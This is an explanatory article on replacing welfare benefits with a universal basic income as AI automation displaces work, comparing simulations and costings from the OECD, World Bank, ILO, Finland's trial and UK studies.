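# Replacing welfare benefits with a universal basic income as AI automates work

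## Basic income, existing benefits and what a replacement means

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every member of a population, with no income test and no duty to work. Ortiz, Behrendt and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to the scholar Juan Luis Vives, who proposed a subsistence minimum for city dwellers in 1526. They also cite Thomas Paine, who in 1797 wanted to give £15 to everyone turning 21 and £10 a year to everyone aged 50 or more. Their paper, *Universal Basic Income proposals in light of ILO standards*, comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work and employment.

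Some governments, economists and AI companies now suggest that people may need a basic income if AI takes over much of their paid work. Paying everyone is expensive, and part of the money could come from cutting or ending existing state benefits. Plans for a basic income range from adding a small payment to the current benefits system to closing most of that system and distributing the money saved.

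### What counts as a basic income

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) is a charity that promotes education about basic income. *The Basic Income Earth Network's Definition of Basic Income* (2020) lists five characteristics. The payment is periodic, which rules out a one-off grant like Paine's £15. It is paid in cash, not food, services or vouchers. It goes to individuals rather than households, and to everyone regardless of means. Nobody has to work, or show willingness to work, to receive it.

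That list does not specify an amount. A full basic income is high enough to cover basic needs, and a partial one is lower. BIEN notes that people dispute both terms, and it has never officially defined them. The distinction matters for existing benefits because someone with no other income could live on a full basic income but would still need other benefits to top up a partial one. Some supporters see a partial payment as a first step towards a full one, while others would rather campaign for the full amount from the start.

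Proposals fall both above and below the poverty line. In 2016 Swiss voters rejected a basic income; Ortiz and colleagues put the proposed amount, 2,500 francs a month for an adult, at 113% of the national poverty line. Philippe Van Parijs and Yannick Vanderborght, two academic advocates, have suggested about €200 a month across the European Union, or 29% of the poverty line. No country pays a full basic income. According to the World Bank's 2020 guide for policymakers, *Exploring Universal Basic Income*, only Mongolia and Iran had run any national version.

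Many countries have a guaranteed minimum income, a means-tested benefit of last resort for people with little or no other income. In its simplest form, it tops up a person's income to a set level. If that level is 10,000 a year, someone with no income receives 10,000, and someone who earns 4,000 receives 6,000. Both end up with 10,000, so the second person gains no income from working. The withdrawal rate (the share of each extra unit of earnings that a claimant loses in reduced benefit) is 100% in this example. With a basic income of 10,000, the second person would have 14,000 before tax. Real schemes all reduce the benefit as earnings rise, though often at a lower rate.

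The negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman championed in the 1960s, softens the withdrawal and moves it into the tax system. People with incomes above a threshold pay tax; people below it receive a fraction of their shortfall from the tax office. This looks very different from paying everybody, yet the two can produce identical incomes. Friedman pointed this out himself, in a passage that the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017) reproduces. His example was a basic income of 1,000 with a 20% tax on all earnings, set against a negative income tax with a threshold of 5,000 and the same 20% rate. Take someone who earns 2,000. Under the basic income, this person receives 1,000, pays 400 in tax and ends with 2,600. Under the negative income tax, the same person falls 3,000 short of the threshold, receives a fifth of that,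 600, and again ends with 2,600. For any earnings *Y*, the two sides match:

*Y* + 1,000 − 0.2*Y* = *Y* − 0.2(*Y* − 5,000)

With a basic income the state pays first and taxes later, whereas with a negative income tax it has to know a person's income before it can pay the right amount. Ortiz and colleagues warn that this is hard where much of the workforce has informal jobs. This requirement could also be awkward for somebody whose job disappears halfway through a tax year.

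Public debate often confuses these schemes. Stanford's *What is Basic Income* reserves the term "guaranteed income" for unconditional payments that target particular residents, but organisers of such trials frequently advertise them as basic income. Ontario's pilot was open to 4,000 people on low incomes and withdrew 50 cents for every dollar they earned, so it was in effect a negative income tax. Finland's gave €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people. The World Bank objects to this loose labelling. Replacing existing benefits raises questions about financing, inflation and the link to pensions, which the World Bank says no pilot can fully answer.

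The choice of mechanism also leaves open what happens to existing benefits. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in *What is universal basic income* (2018), contrasts Friedman, who saw his negative income tax as a way to replace the entire American welfare state, with the British economist Anthony Atkinson, whose "participation income" would have complemented existing programmes and the minimum wage. People would have had to contribute to society in some way to receive Atkinson's payment, so it falls outside BIEN's definition of basic income.

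### What a welfare state already provides

A replacement plan has to deal with several kinds of support that do quite different jobs.

| Kind of support | How people qualify | What replacement plans usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Means-tested cash | Income or savings below a limit | Cancel it |
| Social insurance for working-age people (unemployment, sickness, maternity) | Contributions, usually from wages | Keep earnings-related benefits; sometimes absorb the basic-rate ones |
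| State pensions | Mostly contributions over a working life | Keep them, sometimes with a reduced basic income for pensioners |
| Payments for specific needs (children, disability, housing) | Having the need, sometimes with an income test as well | Often cancel child benefit; differ on disability; leave housing unsettled |
| Services (health care, education, social care) | Residence or need | Keep them |

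Means-tested cash benefits are the obvious ones to replace, because they are already meant to do what a basic income would do. A plan by the American trade unionist Andy Stern and his co-author Lee Kravitz, summarised by Ortiz and colleagues, would pay adults $1,000 a month, funded partly by closing 126 welfare programmes. It would leave public pensions and services in place, and pensioners would qualify only if they had less than $1,000 a month already. The government of Schleswig-Holstein, a state in northern Germany, suggested paying adults €1,000 a month and children €500 in place of social assistance, child benefit and student grants. Finland's trial extended slightly into social insurance. It replaced the basic unemployment and sickness benefits, kept most of the earnings-related ones, and deducted the basic income from earnings-related unemployment pay.

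Social insurance is harder to replace because it pays out when something goes wrong, in proportion to what the person has lost, while a flat payment stays the same. The World Bank therefore argues against assessing a basic income as a substitute for contributory pensions, and describes replacing anything beyond income support as a far more radical step. In a paper for the ILO, Ortiz and colleagues nearly agree: a basic income might replace general social assistance and unemployment benefits, but not the main social insurance schemes. The ILO is not neutral, since its conventions commit member states to social insurance. Its agreement with the World Bank still carries some weight, because Ortiz and colleagues also accuse the Bank of having pressed countries to privatise their pensions.

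Worldwide, employers contribute an average of 14% of covered earnings to social insurance and workers contribute 7%, according to the ILO paper. If a government abolished social insurance and its contributions, employers would keep the larger share of the saving unless wages or other taxes rose to match.

Payments for specific needs are also hard to replace, because two people with the same income may need very different amounts if one of them uses a wheelchair or lives in a city with high rents. Ontario's planners added up to 500 Canadian dollars a month for participants with disabilities, but critics doubted that a single supplement could suit such a varied group. Keeping the old disability benefit avoids this problem but also keeps its assessments, appeals and staff, so a plan that protects everyone with special needs loses some of the simplicity that attracted people to a basic income.

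A few proposals would cancel nearly all cash benefits, including insurance benefits, and divide the money equally. Ortiz and colleagues report that in Japan this would give each person about 616,000 yen a year, half the poverty line for a single adult. Luxembourg came closest to the poverty line among the rich countries they examined, but its payment would still fall 15% short. The payments are low because money that now goes mainly to people who are old, ill or out of work would be shared among the whole population.

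### Gross and net cost

Published cost estimates for the same basic income payment can differ severalfold, often because one is of gross cost and another is of net cost. Gross cost is the payment multiplied by the number of people who receive it. Net cost is the amount transferred between people after each person's extra tax is subtracted from their payment.

In a country of three people who earn 0, 20,000 and 60,000, paying each person 10,000 would cost the government 30,000. If it raised the money with a flat tax on their total earnings of 80,000, the rate would be 37.5%.

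| Earnings | Payment | Tax at 37.5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0 | +10,000 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 7,500 | +2,500 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 22,500 | −12,500 |
| **80,000** | **30,000** | **30,000** | **0** |

The gross cost is 30,000, but only 12,500 moves between people, all of it from the top earner to the other two. The government takes the remaining 17,500 back in tax from the same people who receive it. Anyone earning less than about 26,700 (10,000 divided by 0.375) comes out ahead. A negative income tax with its threshold at that point would leave all three with the same incomes as the basic income would, but the government would record spending of 12,500 instead of 30,000.

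The gross cost still matters because it determines the tax rate, whereas the net cost measures redistribution. Both earners now lose 37.5% of each extra unit they earn, on top of whatever taxes they paid before, which may affect how much they work.

Cancelling existing benefits reduces the cost of a basic income. For the United States, the World Economic Forum article starts from a gross cost of about $3 trillion and a net transfer of about $900 billion, then subtracts the programmes and tax credits that a basic income would replace, to arrive at a figure in the hundreds of billions. This subtraction saves the government money, but the people who were receiving those benefits lose them.

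Suppose the person without earnings already had a means-tested benefit of 8,000, and the government cancels it. The basic income now needs only 22,000 of new money, so the tax drops to 27.5%. Compared with before the reform, the person without earnings gains 2,000, the middle earner gains 4,500 and the top earner loses 6,500. Now suppose the old benefit was 12,000 because it included an amount for disability. Cancelling this larger benefit saves more money, so the tax drops further, to 22.5%. The person without earnings now loses 2,000, while the middle earner gains 5,500 and the top earner loses 3,500.

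### Why automation raises the question

Welfare states depend on paid work in two ways. People earn their rights to unemployment benefit and a pension largely through work, and the money comes largely from wages, through contributions and income tax. When a worker loses a job, the state loses revenue and often gains a claimant. In a recession, the system can support workers who temporarily lose their jobs because most people are still working and paying in. If AI permanently removed many jobs, need would rise while revenue fell by an amount that depends on how far income shifts from wages to profits. Younger people might also never build up the contributions that insurance requires.

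A basic income deals with the first of these problems, since nobody needs a job or a work record to receive it, but by itself it does nothing about the second. If a machine takes the top earner's job in the three-person country with the 37.5% tax, total earnings fall from 80,000 to 20,000, and the tax raises only 7,500, enough for 2,500 each. To keep paying everyone 10,000, the government would have to tax the one remaining worker at 150%. The machine's output presumably earns somebody an income, but a tax on wages does not apply to that income.

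A basic income also does not rise when somebody loses a job. Even if the government found the money, the top earner who had a salary of 60,000 and a basic income of 10,000 would have only the 10,000 after a machine took over the job. Ortiz and colleagues cite critics who argue that unemployment insurance steadies spending across an economy in a way that a constant payment does not, because insurance pays out more when jobs disappear. This is an argument for keeping insurance alongside a basic income, at least while most people still have wages to insure.

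The World Bank guide contrasts two views on whether automation calls for a basic income. Stern wants one as the answer to technological disruption, while the economist Jason Furman argued in 2019 that AI strengthened the case for familiar policies and did not require a new paradigm. Furman was writing before the current generation of AI systems. The guide takes no side, but it notes that a basic income meant to offset automation would have to guarantee a minimum standard of living, which means a full basic income. Ortiz and colleagues estimate that a payment at the poverty line would have a gross cost of about 30% of national income on average in high-income countries. They cite an IMF estimate of 6 to 7% for a payment at a quarter of median income.

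### Where the money comes from, who loses and how long it takes

BIEN's *About basic income* does not specify how large a basic income should be, how to fund it or which other transfers, if any, to cut. Voters therefore learn very little from the label alone and would learn more by asking about those three details.

Besides cancelling existing benefits, a government can fund a basic income through higher taxes on income, consumption or wealth, revenue from natural resources, or the returns from a public investment fund. It can also abolish the tax-free allowance, the amount a person may earn before paying income tax. Each source puts the burden on different people, and some would lose less revenue than others if wages shrank.

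The second is who loses compared with what they receive today, which averages hide. The World Bank simulated replacing selected social assistance programmes with a flat payment in ten low- and middle-income countries, leaving each government's deficit unchanged. Among the poorest fifth of the population, 70% gained, because the old programmes had missed many of them. The other 30% lost between 3.5 and 5% of average disposable income, while the winners gained about 1.7%. These figures do not carry over directly to richer countries, which have larger benefits to cancel. The simulation also leaves out the shame and paperwork that a universal payment would spare people.

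Replacing existing benefits would take time. A government has to pass the laws, build a list of everyone entitled to the payment, and move existing claimants across without leaving them unable to pay their rent. Pension rights that people have built up over forty years would take even longer to unwind. The ILO paper suggests phasing in a basic income, with children and older people as possible first groups, and quotes the IMF to similar effect. That order makes administrative sense, but it would leave the working-age people whom automation threatens until last. Governments can also offer transitional protection, a top-up that stops existing claimants losing money when they move to a new benefit. While they last, these top-ups reduce the savings that were supposed to help pay for the basic income.

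## Replacing working-age benefits in four European countries

The ten countries in the World Bank's simulation had fairly small benefits to cancel. In *Mechanics of replacing benefit systems with a basic income*, Browne and Immervoll (2018) studied Finland, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, which have much larger ones. Both worked at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They used microsimulation, which applies tax and benefit rules to a sample of real households under the existing system and then under the reform, to see who gains and who loses. They took the 2015 system as the existing one and assumed that nobody works more or less because of the reform.

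### What the reform cancels and how it raises money

The simulated reform replaces unemployment benefits, guaranteed minimum incomes, top-ups for low-paid workers, family benefits, student grants and early retirement pensions with a basic income for everyone below the normal retirement age. Children receive a separate rate. The retirement age is 65 for most people, but 62 in France and for British women. People above it keep their pensions and do not receive the basic income. Health care, education and other services do not change.

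Disabled people also keep whatever part of their benefit exceeds the basic income. For example, if the basic income were 500 a month, someone with a disability benefit of 900 would receive the 500 and keep 400 of their disability benefit. Means-tested help with rent continues under its old rules, and the basic income counts as income wherever the cancelled benefits did.

The adult payment starts at each country's guaranteed minimum income for a single person. Italy had no national scheme in 2015, so Browne and Immervoll used the €80 a month that a new benefit began to pay in 2016.

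Cancelling benefits covers only part of the cost, and income tax covers the rest. The basic income is taxable, like a wage, and the tax-free allowance ends, so people pay tax from the first euro or pound they earn. The tax rates and the width of each band stay the same, but every band starts lower by the amount of the old allowance, which costs high earners more. Suppose a country has an allowance of 10,000, then a 20% band that is 30,000 wide, then a 40% rate. Before any tax on the basic income, the reform raises the tax bill from 2,000 to 4,000 for someone who earns 20,000, and from 14,000 to 18,000 for someone who earns 60,000.

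In the UK, the reform initially left a shortfall of £44.3 billion a year, according to the OECD's *Basic income as a policy option* (2017), a technical note on the same simulation. Browne and Immervoll wanted each reform to leave the government's deficit unchanged, so they cut the British payment by 28%. Italy initially had €41.6 billion left over, largely because ending pensions for people below retirement age would save €66 billion, so they could almost double the very low Italian payment. The table shows the final monthly amounts after tax. The poverty line is half of median income.

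| Country | Adult | Child | Poverty line (single person) | Adult payment as share of poverty line | Rise in tax revenue as share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | €527 | €316 | €1,074 | 49% | 10.2% |
| France | €456 | €100 | €909 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Italy | €158 | €158 | €737 | 21% | 2.0% |
| United Kingdom | £230 | £189 | £702 | 33% | 6.1% |

All four schemes are partial basic incomes, and even these need large tax rises. The British payment would cost £169 billion a year, with about £55 billion coming from benefit cuts and £114 billion from taxes. The tax figures are gross, and much of the money would go back to the people who pay it. For a single person with a job in Finland or the UK, a basic income at the minimum-income level is worth about as much as the lost tax allowance. Cutting administration would save little, since it takes only 1 to 6% of social protection spending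 in European countries.

The UK could keep its payment at the starting level of £317 by raising every income tax rate by a quarter, so that a 20% rate became 25%. Other British costings also rely on higher tax rates.

### Six steps from the old system to the new

Browne and Immervoll divide the reform into six steps and calculate average gains and losses at each one.

1. The government cuts every benefit above the guaranteed minimum income down to that level. People with unemployment insurance or an early pension lose most. The UK has few benefits above the minimum, and its only losers at this step are low-earning lone parents with large in-work top-ups.
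2. People on the guaranteed minimum income keep all of it when they earn. This raises some low incomes, though not by much, because most families on the benefit already receive close to the maximum.
3. Households without any benefit start to receive one. The average gain is large, especially in the UK, where means tests, other conditions and incomplete take-up (the share of entitled people who receive a benefit) leave many families with nothing. Poorer households gain less cash than others, as many already had a benefit, but the gain is a larger share of their income.
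4. The payment goes to individuals instead of families. Couples gain, because the old schemes paid two people who live together less than twice the single rate. Lone parents lose the extra support that many of those schemes gave them.
5. The government taxes the payment and ends tax-free allowances. Losses occur at all income levels. High earners lose the most cash, but people on fairly low incomes lose the largest share of what they have. The very poorest escape, because the basic income matches the old minimum after tax.
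6. The payment rises or falls until the budget balances. It goes up by 9% in Finland and 97% in Italy, and down by 2% in France and 28% in the UK. The British cut takes back part of what poorer households gained earlier.

After all six steps, few households have about the same income as before. In Finland, France and the UK, middle-income households are the most likely to gain. They had no means-tested benefits to lose, and their tax-free allowance was worth less to them than to the rich.

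Losses are most common among people aged 55 to 64, the age group that draws early retirement pensions. Many unemployed people also lose because their insurance, like early pensions, is tied to their old wages and pays more than the minimum. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) reports that Finland's earnings-related unemployment benefit averaged €1,371 a month before tax in 2017. The simulated basic income is €527 a month after tax. Not all of these people are poor, since their households may have other income, but those who live entirely on the cancelled benefit lose much of their income.

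Lone parents on low incomes lose partly because the simulation sets the children's rate so that a couple with two children and no earnings receives the same total as before. Suppose the old minimum income was 500 for a single person, 750 for a couple and 200 for each child, so that this couple received 1,150. Two adult basic incomes of 500 now provide 1,000 of that, which leaves 75 for each child. A lone parent with two children drops from 900 to 650, because there is no second adult payment to make up for the low children's rate. The loss would be bigger if the old system also paid lone parents a special supplement. The OECD also tried this rule on Japan and the Netherlands, where it produced a negative payment for children. A government could choose a higher children's rate, at a higher cost. Lone parents who earn more would often gain even under the simulated rule, because the children's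 payment does not shrink as earnings rise.

Browne and Immervoll suggest that a country could avoid most of these losses by giving the basic income only to each new group of young adults, who have not yet earned rights to existing benefits. The change would then take more than forty years to reach the whole working-age population, too slow to help older workers if AI displaced them within the next decade.

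### The effect on poverty

The reform moves some people out of poverty and others into it. The figures are percentages of all people living in households with at least one person below retirement age.

| Country | Poor before | Escape poverty | Fall into poverty | Poor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 7% | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| France | 6% | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Italy | 13% | 4% | 4% | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 10% | 2% | 7% | 15% |

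The people who escape poverty mostly had little or no support under the old rules. In the UK, poverty rises by half because the basic income is below the old minimum income, while inequality falls slightly. The poorest British households gain on average because many had not claimed the benefits they were due, and the richest pay more tax. Households just above the poorest lose money because they had claimed their benefits. Raising taxes to fund a higher payment would prevent some of these losses. In France, the payment is only 2% below the minimum income, so a small tax rise would do little for people who lose an early pension or unemployment insurance.

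### Disability and rent under a flat payment

These poverty rates would presumably be higher if the reform had also cancelled support for disability and rent. Verho and colleagues put the maximum housing benefit for a single person in the Finnish capital region at €413 a month. An unemployed tenant who received this and a basic income of €527 would get 44% of their income from the housing benefit. Raising the basic income enough to replace it would be unaffordable, because most of the extra money would go to people with lower housing costs.

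Keeping these benefits means continuing to administer them. Finland pays some of its housing support through social assistance, so the simulated reform keeps social assistance but sets the non-housing part to zero. Tenants also still lose some of their benefit as they earn more. In Finland, housing benefit falls by 34 cents for each euro a household earns above €300 a month per earner.

Disabled people who are out of work are no better off financially, because their old benefit falls by exactly the amount of the basic income. They do gain some security, since the basic income would continue even if an assessor later decided that they no longer qualified for the rest of the old benefit. Funding these exceptions also requires a lower basic income or higher taxes than a plan that cancels all existing benefits.

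### What has changed since 2015

All four countries have since changed the benefits in the simulation. The UK has merged six working-age benefits into Universal Credit and raised the pension age for women to 66, so a basic income up to pension age would cover more people. Italy brought in a much larger means-tested minimum income in 2019, replaced it with a narrower one in 2024, and has paid a child allowance to nearly all families since 2022. Cancelling those benefits would hurt poor Italians more than the simulation shows. Finland tightened its rules for unemployed people in 2018. Since 2024 it has reduced earnings-related unemployment benefit after the first weeks out of work, which narrows the gap between that benefit and a flat payment. France passed a law in 2023 to raise its minimum pension age from 62 to 64, then suspended the increase in 2025.

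The amounts and poverty rates above therefore describe 2015 and could be quite different today. Two later studies used newer rules and different designs, so they can be used to check whether the general result depends on Browne and Immervoll's choices. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, objected at the time in *The OECD and the problems of basic income* that the outcome would depend on the model of basic income and on what happened to the rest of social protection.

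### Other ways to make the replacement

*A comparison of the fiscal and distributional effects of alternative basic income* (Martinelli and O'Neill, 2019) simulates five ways of combining a basic income with existing benefits, under 2017 rules, in all 28 countries then in the European Union. A gift from Google DeepMind funded the project. Each adult, including pensioners, receives 75% of the national poverty line for a single person. That equals 45% of median income, compared with about 25% in the OECD's simulation for Finland and France. A new flat tax on disposable income, on top of all existing taxes, pays for whatever the benefit cuts do not cover. The table shows averages across the 28 countries.

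| Existing benefits | Extra flat tax | Change in poverty rate | Households in the poorest fifth that lose at least 10% of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stay in full | 51.1% | −88.8% | 0.0% |
| Means-tested benefits fall by up to the amount of the basic income | 49.3% | −71.1% | 0.7% |
| All benefits and pensions fall by up to the amount of the basic income | 36.4% | −26.3% | 2.9% |
| Means-tested benefits end; the others fall as above | 35.9% | −18.5% | 7.2% |
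| All benefits and pensions end | 29.5% | +34.5% | 12.5% |

Replacing all benefits, including pensions, raised poverty in 23 of the 28 countries, and by more than half in nine of them, including Finland and France. Pensioner households lost 22% of their income on average. Martinelli and O'Neill acknowledge that hardly anyone proposes to cancel pensions that people have paid for, so the last row is an extreme case. Still, it shows that even a payment nearly twice as generous as the OECD's cannot make up for all the benefits it would replace.

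In the middle row, people keep the part of each benefit that exceeds the basic income, as they do with disability benefit in the OECD simulation. Martinelli and O'Neill consider this more feasible than abolishing benefits. Poverty falls by about a quarter on average, but people would pay 36% of their remaining disposable income in extra tax. In Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands and a few other countries whose benefits already reach most poor people, poverty barely falls or even rises. The results are much better in Greece, Hungary and Italy, because their old systems left more people out. A less crude tax would probably improve the results everywhere, since the flat tax takes the same share from poor and rich households.

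*Not that basic* (Aerts, Marx and Verbist, 2023) isolates the effect of the funding source more directly. It uses Belgian and Dutch rules from 2019 to compare two ways of funding a payment of about €615 a month to each working-age adult. Both end the basic tax-free allowance or its Dutch equivalent. The first also cancels the other tax reliefs for people below pension age but keeps social benefits. The second keeps those reliefs but cancels child benefits, social assistance, unemployment benefits, survivor benefits and early retirement benefits.

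Funding a basic income by cancelling tax reliefs reduced poverty from 11.0% to 7.0% in Belgium and from 11.6% to 9.9% in the Netherlands. Cancelling social benefits instead raised it to 12.3% in Belgium and 14.2% in the Netherlands. Among Belgian children, poverty fell from 12.3% to 3.7% when tax reliefs were cancelled and rose to 16.5% when social benefits were. Tax reliefs go mainly to people with higher incomes, whereas social benefits go more to people with low incomes, so sharing out the money equally lowers poverty in the first case and raises it in the second.

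Doubling the payment to about €1,230, the poverty line in this study, raised the cost to more than a fifth of GDP in both Belgium and the Netherlands, so Aerts and colleagues had to cancel the social benefits and raise taxes as well. With progressive taxes, poverty fell to 7.5% in Belgium and 9.0% in the Netherlands. Belgian poverty was slightly lower with the €615 payment and tax reliefs cancelled. With a flat tax, Dutch poverty rose to 17.9%. They assume that everyone claims the benefits they are due, so their estimates leave out the gains of people who currently do not.

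The national studies that Aerts and colleagues list also disagree. A Finnish study found that a basic income of €573 a month before tax would increase poverty, while merging several benefits under a single withdrawal rate of 65% would reduce it. A French study found that poverty would fall under a much smaller payment, about €2,000 a year, combined with a 48% flat tax. Browne and Immervoll's results are therefore evidence about one kind of replacement, in which a modest flat payment takes the place of most working-age insurance. The best-supported finding in these studies is that cancelling benefits that already reach poor people tends to make some of them poorer.

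### Finland's experiment with unemployed people

The OECD simulation leaves out how people might respond to a basic income. Finland tested part of that response in 2017 and 2018, in what Verho and colleagues call the first nationwide randomised basic income experiment in an advanced economy. Kela randomly selected 2,000 people who had received its minimum unemployment benefits in November 2016 and paid them €560 a month, tax-free, for two years. For people without work, this was about as much as the old benefit after tax. Participants no longer had to look for work and kept the whole payment if they found a job. Participation was compulsory, so the most motivated people could not select themselves into the trial.

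The government announced the experiment in May 2015 and originally wanted to include people with jobs. The tax authority said it could not change its systems in time, and ministers did not want a delay, so they limited the trial to unemployed people and left taxes unchanged. Parliament passed the law on 13 December 2016. It came into force on 1 January 2017, so even this small trial took 19 months to start after it was announced.

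Verho and colleagues compared the 2,000 with similar people who stayed on the old benefits. Someone who took a job at €2,000 a month lost an average of 65.5% of the wages to taxes and reduced benefits under the old rules, but only 42.5% with the basic income. Yet in 2017 the basic income group worked only 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more, so the true effect could easily have been zero.

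In 2018 the difference grew to 6.6 days, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.9. That January the government tightened the conditions for unemployment benefits, and the new rules affected the comparison group more than the basic income group, so the second-year figure mixes the effects of both policies.

Participants were free to stop looking for work, but they still spent almost 100 days on average in employment programmes in 2017, according to *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment effects*, a summary from VATT, the research institute where two of the study's authors worked. Verho and colleagues think the main reason is that these programmes paid attendees a supplement.

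The trial's participants had particular difficulty finding work. Many were long-term unemployed, a third had only basic schooling and a quarter had an immigrant background. The results may not apply to qualified accountants or programmers who lose their jobs to AI and would first receive the much higher earnings-related benefit. The participants also knew that the payments would end after two years.

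The experiment left taxes unchanged, so it made work more attractive than a self-funding basic income would for many Finns. In the OECD simulation, which abolishes tax-free allowances, a childless single person who takes a job at two-thirds of the average wage loses the same share of earnings as before the reform. The sole earner in a childless couple loses 20 percentage points less, but a second earner loses 20 points more.

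## Why two British costings of a basic income disagree

In the OECD simulation, a British payment of £230 a month raised poverty by half. Widerquist and Arndt (2023), in *The Cost of Basic Income in the United Kingdom*, costed a payment almost three times as large, at £8,040 a year for each adult and £4,020 for each child. They concluded that it would cut poverty by 72% at a net cost of £45 billion a year, or 2% of GDP. Luke Martinelli, co-author of the 28-country comparison, argued in *A Basic Income Trilemma* (2019) that a British basic income cannot be affordable, adequate and simple all at once. Both costings apply closely related microsimulation models to the same national household survey, so the disagreement comes mainly from the researchers' assumptions and what they counted as a cost.

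### From £472 billion to £45 billion

Two adults living together would receive about £16,080, the British poverty line for a couple (60% of median income). An adult living alone would receive £8,040, well short of the single person's line of £10,774. The couple's line is less than twice the single person's because sharing a home saves money, so no flat individual payment can match both.

The cost also depends on the tax rate. Widerquist and Arndt use the term "net beneficiaries" for people whose payment exceeds the income tax they pay, and they tax all the earnings of this group at 50%. A single adult who earns *Y* therefore has a net gain of:

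8,040 − 0.5*Y*

| Earnings | Payment | Tax at 50% | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £8,040 | £0 | £8,040 |
| £8,000 | £8,040 | £4,000 | £4,040 |
| £16,080 | £8,040 | £8,040 | £0 |

This person breaks even at £16,080. Anyone who earns more than that repays the whole payment in tax, so they add nothing to the net cost. Larger households receive more payments, so they break even at higher earnings, about £48,240 for a couple with two children. 54% of families are net beneficiaries, and their net gains add up to £139 billion, compared with a gross cost of £472 billion.

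With a 40% tax, the single adult would break even only at £20,100, and the net cost would be higher. With a 100% tax, they would break even at £8,040 and the net cost would be much lower, but people earning less than that would gain nothing from working, as under the simplest guaranteed minimum income. The gross cost would be £472 billion at any of these rates. A low net cost can therefore mean that low earners face high tax rates.

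Widerquist and Arndt get from £139 billion to £45 billion in two more steps. They first subtract £130 billion for existing benefits that would end, which leaves about £10 billion after rounding. They then add £35 billion because the 50% tax replaces the income tax that net beneficiaries pay now. For example, a single adult earning £16,080 paid about £700 in income tax in 2019–20, and the government would have to find that £700 elsewhere.

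The benefits that end include Universal Credit (the main means-tested benefit for people of working age) apart from its housing element, tax credits, child benefit, contributory unemployment benefit and the state pension. Help with rent and most disability benefits stay. A pensioner living alone on the full new state pension received about £8,770 in 2019–20, so £8,040 would be a cut. Widerquist and Arndt compensate only losers in the poorest fifth of the population, which costs £15 million. In the next two fifths, most net beneficiaries gain, but a minority lose more from the cancelled benefits than they receive.

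A larger gap in the costing involves National Insurance, the contributions that British workers and employers pay on wages. The costing also assumes an end to these contributions, on the grounds that contributory benefits would no longer exist. The £130 billion includes the saving from ending those benefits, but the calculation leaves out the lost contributions. National Insurance raised well over £100 billion in 2019–20, and replacing that revenue would more than triple the headline cost of £45 billion.

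Widerquist and Arndt also do not say who would pay the £45 billion. They set no tax rate for people above the break-even point and advise against relying on income tax alone, because high earners would then face extremely high rates. They prefer taxes on wealth, natural resources and finance. Some of the gains they report would shrink once taxes rose to cover the cost. Among net beneficiaries, households earning £35,000 to £40,000 gain £3,706 on average, more than the £2,442 for those earning £10,000 to £15,000.

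The fall in poverty from 17.9% to 5.0% is measured against the poverty line from before the reform. The payment would raise median income, and therefore the official poverty line, by roughly 16%, so official poverty would fall by less.

### Martinelli's three schemes

Martinelli starts from the familiar dilemma that a modest payment replacing existing benefits leaves many claimants poorer, while one high enough to protect them needs very large tax rises. A government can avoid this by paying a small basic income and keeping existing benefits to top it up. But claimants then still face means tests, job-search rules and high withdrawal rates, so the scheme loses much of a basic income's appeal.

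He simulated one scheme for each of these options. The two full schemes replace most benefits but keep help with rent and local tax. The partial scheme keeps all benefits and counts the basic income as income in the means tests. All three abolish the tax-free allowance and charge National Insurance on all earnings.

| | Partial | Moderate full | Generous full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly payment: child | £20 | £67 | £100 |
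| Weekly payment: working-age adult | £60 | £73 | £100 |
| Weekly payment: pensioner | £40 | £159 | £200 |
| Gross cost | £159bn | £287bn | £388bn |
| Cost after savings on other benefits | £136bn | £163bn | £257bn |
| Rise in every income tax rate (percentage points) | 3 | 7.5 | 18 |
| Fall in poverty rate (percentage points) | 2.9 | about 1 | about 6 |
| People whose household loses at least 10% of its income | 1.9% | 9.5% | 18% |
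| Fall in number of people in households on means-tested benefits | 15% | 49% | 61% |

The moderate scheme costs more than the partial one and does less to reduce poverty. Pensioner poverty falls by six points, but child poverty rises slightly, and more than a quarter of lone-parent households lose at least a tenth of their income. The generous scheme cuts poverty by a third. It has the most losers, mainly in the richer half of the population. Workers would pay 50% in income tax and National Insurance on all earnings up to £45,000, and 70% on earnings between £45,000 and £150,000. Martinelli considers this scheme unaffordable.

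The partial scheme has few losers and needs only a small rise in tax rates, although it also abolishes the tax-free allowance, which is itself a large tax increase. Its weakness is that 40% of the people in households that relied on the main out-of-work benefits would still rely on them, and would go through the same assessments for less money. Martinelli suggests that some might stop claiming and end up poorer than before.

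Three simulations can illustrate a trilemma but cannot prove that every possible scheme would face it. Affordability is also a matter of judgement. Martinelli considers the moderate scheme arguably at the limit, but a government facing mass unemployment might set a different one. He limits the argument to basic incomes funded by taxes on earnings, so it does not cover a payment from a public wealth fund (a state-owned pool of investments).

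### The same tax rate, two verdicts

Widerquist and Arndt's £45 billion and Martinelli's £257 billion measure different things. Martinelli's figure is what taxes must raise after savings on other benefits, including money that goes straight back to the people who paid it. On that measure, Widerquist and Arndt's scheme would cost £472 billion minus £130 billion, or £342 billion, even before replacing any lost taxes. This is more than Martinelli's generous scheme because the payments are higher. Widerquist and Arndt's £8,040 a year is about £155 a week, while Martinelli's scheme pays working-age adults £100 a week.

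Martinelli's generous scheme and the scheme that Widerquist and Arndt consider affordable tax low earners at the same rate. Both take 50% of each pound earned by a worker on an ordinary wage.

| Assumption | Widerquist and Arndt | Martinelli's generous scheme | Fact or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as cost | Money that moves between people | Money that taxes must raise | Choice of definition |
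| Tax on low earners | 50%, replacing existing taxes on wages | 50%, including National Insurance | Choice |
| Tax on high earners | Not set | 70 to 75% | Choice |
| National Insurance | Ends | Stays, on all earnings | Choice, but the lost revenue is a fact |
| Pensioners | Same payment as other adults | Twice the working-age payment | Choice |
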